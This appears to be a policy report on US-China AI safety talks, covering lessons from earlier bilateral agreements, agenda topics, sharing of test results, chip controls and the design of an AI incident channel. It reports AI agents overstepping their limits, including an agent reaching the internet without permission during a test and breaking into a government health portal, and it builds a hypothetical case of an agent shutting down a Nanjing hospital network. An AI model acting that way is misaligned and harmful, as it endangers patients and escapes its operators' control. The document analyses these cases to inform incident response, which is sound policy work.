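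The controls also changed what traffickers bought. The 2019 rule defined the drugs by their chemical structure, so chemists could not evade it by slightly altering a compound. Sales of ingredients replaced direct shipments of finished fentanyl, and each time regulators listed one ingredient, traffickers had a reason to look for another. An AI rule would face similar evasion. A developer could get around a rule that named particular models by renaming or retraining one. Even if the rule covered a whole class of dangerous abilities, companies might still sell the training data and tools that customers need to build those abilities themselves.

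American deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone fell 34 percent, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, and provisional figures show a further fall in 2025. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggest that a major supply disruption was responsible, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". They found that deaths also fell in Canada. Fentanyl seized in the United States became less pure, and Reddit users mentioned shortages more often from mid-2023. But the researcher Dasgupta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had also changed their behaviour to protect themselves, so deaths do not change in proportion to supply. Liu likewise considers the supply explanation plausible but unproven.

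Even if supply was the cause, the summit between Biden and Xi in November 2023 could not have started the decline in deaths, because it began in the middle of that year, months before they restored cooperation. Later Chinese controls may have prolonged it. As with the hacking pledge, an improvement that began before an agreement is poor evidence that the agreement worked. Washington evidently still wanted more, because it asked China again to restrict fentanyl ingredients at the September 2026 summit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

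### The 2022 agreement on inspecting audit firms

The best-kept promise concerned audit inspections. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an audit regulator Congress created in 2002, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused the PCAOB full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

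Congress then added a penalty in the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. Around 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the American account, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff would see complete, unredacted papers and interview anyone involved. China's securities regulator said that the inspectors would obtain the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. So Chinese regulators had to allow the inspections, and the audit firms had to hand over their files.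 Beijing also revised its confidentiality rules to drop a requirement that Chinese regulators lead such inspections.

To check whether the PCAOB had full access, more than 30 of its staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong in autumn 2022 examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. These findings suggest the access was real, since a Chinese government that controlled what the inspectors saw would probably have shown them better work. In November 2023 the board also fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million.

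Beijing had some room to protect sensitive files without breaking the agreement. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but leaving was also likely to put their audit files beyond the inspectors' reach in future.

The agreement was about finance, so applying it to AI is again an inference. It suggests that Beijing will admit foreign inspectors when Chinese companies would otherwise lose something valuable. Chinese developers that want American business customers have a similar incentive, and MacCarthy's plan for certifying open models would use it. But a developer could follow the state-owned companies' example and keep its most sensitive model off the American market. An AI laboratory also has more to hide than an auditor, whose papers mostly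 describe past transactions.

### Crisis contact at sea and by telephone

The US and Chinese militaries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings on the safety of encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and for special meetings on particular concerns. Officers on each side had to attend and then change how their crews behaved. The two sides can discuss what has gone wrong, but the agreement provides no inspectors.

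The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, though the two countries later discussed the collision under it. In August 2022 China cancelled meetings under the agreement, along with other military talks, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes the agreement as a model for AI and argues that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, which supports this argument, but its meetings stopped when tension was high and contact would have been most valuable.

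In 2008 the two governments agreed to set up a separate Defence Telephone Link for urgent contact. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

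The technology worked, but Chinese leaders apparently thought that taking the call would make them look weak or would excuse the American action. Kimmel fears that they would refuse a hotline call about a politically sensitive AI incident for the same reasons. The comparison is reasonable, particularly because the balloon dispute was about whether an intrusion was deliberate, as a dispute over a runaway agent would be. The missed call did limited harm because the balloon was already down, but an unanswered warning about an agent still moving through hospital networks could do much more. That is a reason not to rely only on defence ministers for the AI incident channel.

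### Whether international law already creates a duty

International law contains two obligations that come close to a duty to control domestic AI companies. One is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. The best-known case is *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada over fumes from a private metal smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1938 and 1941 the tribunal awarded damages, held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and ordered controls on the smelter.

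In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed rules in its articles on preventing hazardous activities from causing harm across borders. A state should require prior permission for such an activity, base its decision on a risk assessment, and notify countries that might be harmed. In an emergency it should warn them without delay. The articles cover even a small chance of disastrous harm, so they suit catastrophic risks well. They have never become a treaty, but they partly restate customary law, which binds states without one.

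Lawyers dispute how far any of this extends to software. The 2001 articles apply only to harm from the "physical consequences" of an activity. An AI agent that opened the valves of a chemical plant might qualify, but one that copied bank records probably would not. In the smelter case the fumes crossed the border directly, whereas a published model usually causes harm through a criminal who uses it. Due diligence requires reasonable effort, not a particular result, and there is no agreement on what reasonable effort means for a developer that publishes a model.

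Governments also disagree about whether a specific duty of this kind exists for computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does, while Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established one. A 2015 report by a UN expert group included a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. China and the United States welcomed that report in the same text that contained their hacking pledge. But the norm covers only what a state knowingly allows, so a government would not breach it if its own company had kept the acts secret from it.

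The other obligation is firmer but narrower. Security Council Resolution 1540, which both countries voted for in April 2004, binds every UN member. It requires them to prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others do so. They must also control related materials and enforce those controls. The required laws would clearly cover a Chinese or American company that deliberately helped a group build a biological weapon.

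The resolution is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that could help such a group. It defines related materials to include technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or a national control list covers it. A government could argue that this part of the resolution does not apply to a model that no treaty or list covers. Listing models that fail a biology test would make the duty much clearer, though China's draft export list does not select models that way. The resolution does not cover ordinary cyberattacks, and the committee that oversees it collects reports from governments but does not punish them.

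### What went with compliance

Three features seem to have helped earlier agreements: they involved something outsiders could count, a domestic authority could make the relevant people comply, and failure had consequences.

| Promise | What outsiders could count | Who could enforce it at home | Cost of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state hacking for commercial gain (2015) | Break-ins that security companies detected | The state, over its own units | Threat of sanctions | Large fall, mostly under way already, then a relapse |
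| Help against private hackers (2015) | Requests and answers | Police and prosecutors | None specified | No meaningful answer about Boyusec |
| Fentanyl controls | Chemicals listed, but few signs of enforcement | Drug regulators, customs and police | Tariffs | New rules, uncertain enforcement |
| Audit inspections (2022) | Files opened and staff interviewed | Securities regulator and finance ministry | Loss of US listings | Complete access that autumn |
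| Defence telephone | Calls answered | Military leaders | None specified | Call declined in 2023 |

The audit agreement had all three features in their strongest form and produced the clearest compliance. The telephone link had the first two, since anyone can count an unanswered call and Chinese leaders could have ordered someone to pick up, but calls still went unanswered, which shows that those two features are not enough. So few cases cannot prove a rule, and the audit agreement also required less of China than the others did, because China had to open files rather than suppress a profitable trade.

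The form of the penalty mattered as well as its size. A Chinese company could keep its American listing if the inspections went ahead, whatever else the two governments disagreed about. Tariffs and sanctions were easier to mistake for part of the wider trade dispute, and a threat gives Beijing little reason to comply if it expects to be punished either way.

Most of this evidence is about whether China did what the United States wanted, and very little of it shows whether Washington would hold American companies to a promise made to Beijing. For AI, the weak point might well be American compliance. If Trump promised Xi that American developers would test whether their models could help people misuse pathogens, he would rely mainly on the companies' voluntary agreements to keep that promise.

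## What should be on the agenda, who should attend and when to warn the other side

The two governments have agreed to exchange views and to open an incident channel, but have published neither an agenda for the talks nor terms for the channel. In September 2026 Kimmel, the former US diplomat, tried to find out which subjects were worth discussing. Thirteen people rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and the other six take part in unofficial talks on AI safety.

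Four topics led when Kimmel combined the two scores:

- the help that current or near-future models could give with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk, the subject of the 2024 statement

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. Part of this gap probably reflects who was in each group. The former officials have watched talks with China collapse over unrelated crises, while the other group takes part in unofficial talks, and people who expect nothing from such talks are unlikely to join them.

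The survey is too small to rank the topics. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a 95 percent margin of error of about

2.2 × √(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 1.2

points, on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. A single former official who changed a rating from 2 to 5 would raise that group's average by 0.43. Even this calculation assumes a random sample, whereas Kimmel chose the participants from personal contacts and referrals. The former officials were also all American, so their ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept. The results are best read as a list of plausible topics from experienced people, with a warning that those who have negotiated with China expect little.

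Kimmel took some of the topics from an earlier study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), so the two do not independently confirm each other. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and others, sorted 430 passages by subject, and judged how far the two countries' views overlapped.

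| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; fragile or unexplainable models | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; limits on inputs; pilot schemes |

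The documents overlap most on ordinary product quality, while Kimmel's panel put weapons first. Topics with moderate overlap are more promising for the agenda than those with strong overlap, because officials would recognise the problem but still have more to learn from each other. The evidence is also old. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that was no longer in force when they published.

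### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Preventing AI from helping people get biological and chemical weapons should be at the top of the agenda, because neither government wants private groups to have them. Kimmel would start with a working group that exchanges information that is easy to share, then move on to closer technical cooperation if that goes well.

At its first meeting, the group could discuss a difference between Chinese and American approaches to judging whether a model is dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a test by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused instead on how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A model that recites a paragraph about a toxic chemical from a widely available library book would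 fail a content test, although it has made nobody more dangerous. Another model might pass the test and be far more dangerous, because it helps a beginner work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing without ever mentioning a weapon. The experts could compare the two approaches without sharing instructions for making weapons. American delegates could also ask why a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard in 2024 and left them out of a later draft.

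Hacking is harder to discuss because both governments do it. Still, as a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues, it should be on the agenda because the latest American models have found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon match them. The talks could cover criminal hacking and accidents and leave state operations to other channels. That boundary will sometimes fail, as it did under the 2015 hacking pledge, but without it the two sides would spend each meeting trading accusations.

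Repairing shared software is the most practical cyber topic. Suppose an American developer's model finds a flaw in an open-source program that hospitals in both countries use. The developer could report it privately to the program's volunteer maintainers, who would publish a repair for everyone. Chinese hospitals would be safer, and Beijing would not have learned of the flaw before the repair was ready. Each government would have to refrain from asking its companies to leave useful flaws unreported for its spies to use, and neither could easily check that the other was doing so. Kimmel thinks a joint statement of principles might help, but warns that the work itself needs close cooperation.

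This would also ease the dispute over Chinese access to American models such as Mythos. Tsinghua CISS warns in a commentary that each country's security measures against the other's AI products could undermine the dialogue. Full access would give a rival state a powerful hacking tool, so Washington is right to refuse it. But Chinese defenders mainly need to know which of their systems are vulnerable, and repairs to shared software would meet much of that need. Those repairs wouldn't help with software that only China uses. For that, a Chinese company would need a domestic model or a supervised service from an American developer, which neither government seems likely to approve soon.

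### Loss of control

American officials tried to discuss loss of control in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

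The subject is less theoretical now. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, warns that AI shows a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy". Before the May summit, ambassador Xie Feng said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

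Some people in China draw a different conclusion. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry American developers, and said Chinese companies might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". A Chinese delegate who shares that view has little reason to discuss a slowdown but should still want to ask the Americans what went wrong in July.

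The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted a serious conversation about loss of control at the September talks, but Kimmel's panel did not place it among the leading topics. An agenda item limited to what AI agents have already done would fit both positions. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe presenting such an approach in Shanghai and Beijing in April. Kelly, a former FBI agent, explained how to adapt methods that intelligence agencies use to spot early signs of a crisis. One sign might be an AI agent that reaches the internet without permission during a test, as OpenAI's staff saw in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The two governments could compare lists of such signs without agreeing on whether superintelligence is near.

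### What testers can safely tell each other

Experts can do harm by explaining their tests in too much detail. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, distinguishes between proliferation, or spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive capabilities, and unintended disclosure of a country's own capabilities.

Proliferation and disclosure need different rules. Proliferation could hurt both countries, because a dangerous method that leaked from either delegation would be available to criminals everywhere. The two governments should therefore agree in advance to keep such material out of the talks, even if one delegation is willing to share it. Disclosure mainly harms the country that discloses, so each government can decide for itself how much to reveal.

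| Information | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to compare people who use AI with people who use only the internet | Yes | It improves the test and teaches nothing about weapons |
| What result counts as a failure, and what the developer must do next | Yes | The other side can judge whether the rule is serious |
| The harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one | In general terms | The exact choice may show which step is hardest |
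| The questions and correct answers | No | They could teach an attacker or help a developer prepare for the test |
| A request that defeats a model's safeguards | Only with that model's developer | The developer can repair the fault before others learn of it |
| The score of an unreleased model | Each government decides | It may reveal how advanced the model is |

Testers who defeat an open-weight model's safeguards should tell the developer first and give it time to act, even though the developer can fix the model only in its next version.

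The table leaves out much of what would most help an experienced laboratory. That is acceptable at first, because the simpler exchange would show whether the two sides mean the same thing by "dangerous model". If they later want to compare questions, a few specialists could meet separately under stricter rules.

### Whether to trade chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading chip controls for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, Domino Theory reports. McGuire wants to tighten the controls during the talks, and thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would close the gap.

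An offer of chips might also achieve less than Mallaby hopes. Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* and The Straits Times. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for more advanced chips, which Washington would be least willing to sell.

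Timing is another difficulty, because a chip works for years after delivery but a government can stop enforcing a testing rule in a week. If China broke its side of the bargain, the United States could not take the chips back.

If Washington ever wanted to trade computing power for safeguards, it could license rented access, which is easier to withdraw than exported chips, and cancel the licence after a breach. The US rules of 16 November make this possible. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*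 (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them.

The same figures show why the rules cannot replace safeguards. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 760 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. Under the rules, any Chinese developer could still rent that many chips but no more, however careful or careless it is.

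Most specialists would keep export controls on chips out of the safety talks. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after Biden and Xi met in California in 2023, called any attempt to settle export controls in the dialogue a nonstarter and advised leaving out American complaints about Chinese surveillance too. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them.

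But Global Times reported that the first AI exchange of 2026 took place under the trade consultation mechanism, and Bessent's department, the Treasury, also worked on the new chip rules. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), described them in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury is therefore discussing safety with Beijing while helping to write the restrictions that Beijing resents most.

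It would be better to keep chips out of any bargain over basic safeguards. Testing AI models for pathogen risks and reporting runaway agents are worth doing even without concessions in return. The AI group could have its own chairs and timetable within the trade mechanism, so that a tariff dispute need not cancel its meeting. Each government could also promise not to base sanctions or export controls on information the other volunteers in these talks, while remaining free to act on what it learns elsewhere.

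A limit on training, by contrast, would require large sacrifices from both countries, and the governments would have to count chips to enforce it. They could hardly negotiate such a limit without discussing chips, but neither government is close to accepting one, which is a reason to postpone discussing chips.

### Who should attend

Senior economic officials can chair the talks, but they need people with them who know how to test a model and people who can give orders to companies. Neither country has all of these people in one institution.

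On the American side, CAISI has the best contacts with developers but few resources. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, while British developers released one. If CAISI spent its whole budget testing those 59 models, it would have about $250,000 for each and nothing left for talks with China or a night duty officer.

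China has more regulators and no single equivalent of CAISI. Lee and Hedlin note that the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the science ministry share oversight. Several of them might therefore have to answer even a simple American question, such as who would stop the release of a model that failed a biology test.

A workable delegation could divide the jobs like this. The pairings are a suggestion, and neither government has announced them.

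| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks and settle disputes between agencies | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng's team |
| Keep the channel within wider diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Explain tests and judge the other side's | CAISI | A laboratory that the Cyberspace Administration names |
| Explain what companies must do | Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration and industry ministry |
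| Respond to attacks on networks | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | National computer emergency response team |

Talks on military AI need different participants. Godek and Elmgren of IAPS propose adapting existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, and including both military and civilian cybersecurity officials in the subgroups of a standing dialogue. Separating the two seems sensible, because a dispute over drones should not stop civilian experts from discussing hospital networks.

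### How companies can contribute without steering the talks

Companies know things that no official does, such as how an agent escaped or how often a filter fails. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists their absence as one reason to doubt that an alert system will work. But they also have money at stake. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, and Chinese developers want foreign customers to keep trusting their open models. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, attended the May and September summits, when his company's chips were in dispute.

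Kimmel proposes using the companies' expertise while leaving the decisions to officials. Washington could ask for public comments before each round, as it did for the new Board of Trade. It could ask which safety measures would fail without the other government's help, and which good practices industry already supports. Written answers would let competitors, academics and safety researchers challenge a company's claims, which they cannot do when the company speaks privately to the Treasury secretary.

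Company engineers could join technical sessions on specific subjects, such as how to stop a runaway AI agent, and leave before officials discuss what to promise. Each government should invite more than one developer, including at least one that publishes its models and one that does not. Officials should ask engineers to describe failures at their own company before commenting on failures at others.

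Unofficial talks offer more freedom. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes a dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025, when former officials and experts from academia, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for four days of off-the-record discussion. Participants made recommendations to both governments, which could accept or ignore them. The Korea Times column proposes direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. These would be faster than diplomacy in an emergency, but companies would need clear permission to use them, because an engineer who described a flaw to a Chinese counterpart might worry about breaking export rules.

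### What the incident channel would be for

The incident channel could do more than carry emergency calls. Godek and Elmgren propose four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

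The first two prepare for the third. Officials who exchanged ordinary reports every month would already know each other's names and vocabulary when something serious happened, and would notice if the line stopped working.

Lawfare had already published a case for an AI hotline, either as a dedicated line or as an addition to existing ones. The article includes a scenario in which China uses the hotline to warn of a dangerous system in a third country. Lucy Luo, now a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, had also examined the feasibility of a US-China hotline in an earlier research position, according to her Carnegie profile.

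*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, offers the most detailed design. Their channel would be voluntary, civilian and limited to technical facts. It would not assign blame, and other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by a state. They suggest that the State Department and CAISI host it for the US, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration for China. Existing lines lack technical staff, and the Defence Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, during which a runaway agent that reached another hospital every six hours would reach eight more.

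The State Department has run the US end of a nuclear risk centre for decades, so it has the staff and habits for such work. But Elmgren and Koh wrote before the Treasury took over the AI talks. If the Treasury ran the channel too, warnings would reach a powerful official quickly, but the same office also deals with Beijing on tariffs and sanctions. A technical office that reports to both departments would be safer.

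### What should trigger a warning

The two sides would have to decide which events belong in the channel, and experts' suggestions differ widely. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

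| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's | Elmgren and Koh's |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads files on a foreign government's health portal and does little damage | Yes | No | No |
| An agent shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the response is large enough |
| A gang steals a leading model's parameters and spreads them | Not unless an agent broke in | Not until someone uses them | Probably, since they give this as an example |

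The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal resembles the first row. Under two of the three approaches, nobody would have to report such an event to Beijing if it happened in China. But a low threshold could hide the serious cases among minor ones. If agents from one country entered 300 foreign systems in a year and endangered lives in three of them, only three of the 300 urgent calls would be about danger to life.

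Two levels of warning would avoid much of this problem. The governments could send each other a short written notice within a few days of any confirmed break-in by an agent, and call immediately when people's lives or essential services are in danger. The American proposal in September covered incidents that could threaten national security. That would be a poor test for either level, because an official could say that an attack on one hospital, however damaging, did not meet it.

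Triolo also notes that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin show that the United States is far from having one. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the September accord sets no deadline for telling regulators. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot make companies use them.

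Elmgren and Koh agree that poor domestic reporting would weaken the channel, but would not wait for it to improve. They are probably right, because naming contacts and agreeing on a form will take months, and Congress may take longer to pass a law. The channel would also have one use from the first day: a government whose hospital was under attack could ask the other, "Is this one of yours?" As the Hugging Face attack suggests, the victim may often be the first to call. The government receiving the call would still have to find the operator quickly. American officials could telephone the handful of leading US developers within an hour. This would be harder for Chinese officials, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models by Bloomberg Intelligence's count. They would need an up-to-date list of emergency contacts at companies.

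### An agent disrupts a hospital

Suppose a California company sets an AI agent to collect medical statistics. The agent cannot find them, breaks into a hospital network in Nanjing and changes settings until the system that stores scans and prescriptions shuts down. Nurses turn to paper records, and ambulances take new patients elsewhere. The agent is still running. The table's second column describes a good response, and the third lists what the two governments have not publicly settled.

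| Step | A good response | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | An engineer notices the foreign connections, and the company tells a federal agency within two hours | Which agency, how quickly, and whether the company has to report at all |
| Assessment | CAISI's duty officer reads the logs and sees that a hospital is in danger | What counts as an incident, and who decides at night |
| Notification | The officer sends the Chinese contact the facts needed to protect the hospital | Who answers, in what language, and how soon |
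| Containment | The company stops the agent while the hospital blocks its connections | Who can order the company to act, and whether its engineers may speak to the hospital |
| Call to leaders | Officials inform both presidents if patients die or the agent reaches other essential systems | How much harm requires the call |
| Follow-up | Both sides exchange a written account and review it together | What they publish, who pays, and whether either may use the account for sanctions |

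California's reporting law would help with the first step only if it covered both the developer and the shutdown. Even the 24 hours it allows for reporting an imminent danger to life would be a long time for a hospital to go without prescriptions.

The warning should be short. The Chinese contact needs the agent's internet addresses, the accounts it has used, what it has changed, whether it is still active and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. The sender need not describe the model or explain why it misbehaved. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel, but for the warning to be useful, the sender has to disclose that the agent belongs to an American company. The two governments would therefore have to allow the channel to be used to identify a system's operator and leave arguments about the operator's motives for later.

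Chinese officials might suspect an attack disguised as an accident. The company could give them some evidence by announcing the exact time it would stop the agent, say 09:40 in Nanjing. If the hostile traffic ended then, the hospital would know that the caller had found the right agent and could control it. This would not prove an accident, because an attacker could stage the same thing, but it would give both sides a reason to wait before retaliating. If the traffic continued, the company would learn that a copy was running somewhere else.

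Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. An incident affecting one hospital might not qualify, but one affecting ten hospitals or a regional power grid should. Officials ought to agree on the threshold beforehand, because a duty officer who fears waking a president unnecessarily may wait too long.

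Whether anyone used the channel again would depend on the follow-up. The company should report within a few weeks how the agent got in and what it has changed since, and Chinese experts should be able to ask questions. If Washington kept the report from them, Beijing would have little reason to be open the next time a Chinese system caused an accident in the United States. American developers would resist making another report if Beijing used this one to ban the company's products. A claim for the hospital's losses could go to a court or to separate talks, so that the engineers looking for the fault need not argue about money.

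If the agent belonged to a company in Hangzhou and the hospital were in Texas, the steps would be the same but the gaps would differ. China's regulators could more easily order a company to act than American officials can, but an agent used only inside the company would fall outside the registration rules. The larger doubt is whether Beijing would call at all. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks that after a major security incident China might close itself off rather than share what had happened, as it did with COVID (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). The hospital would then have to cut its own connections and work from paper until it found the fault itself.
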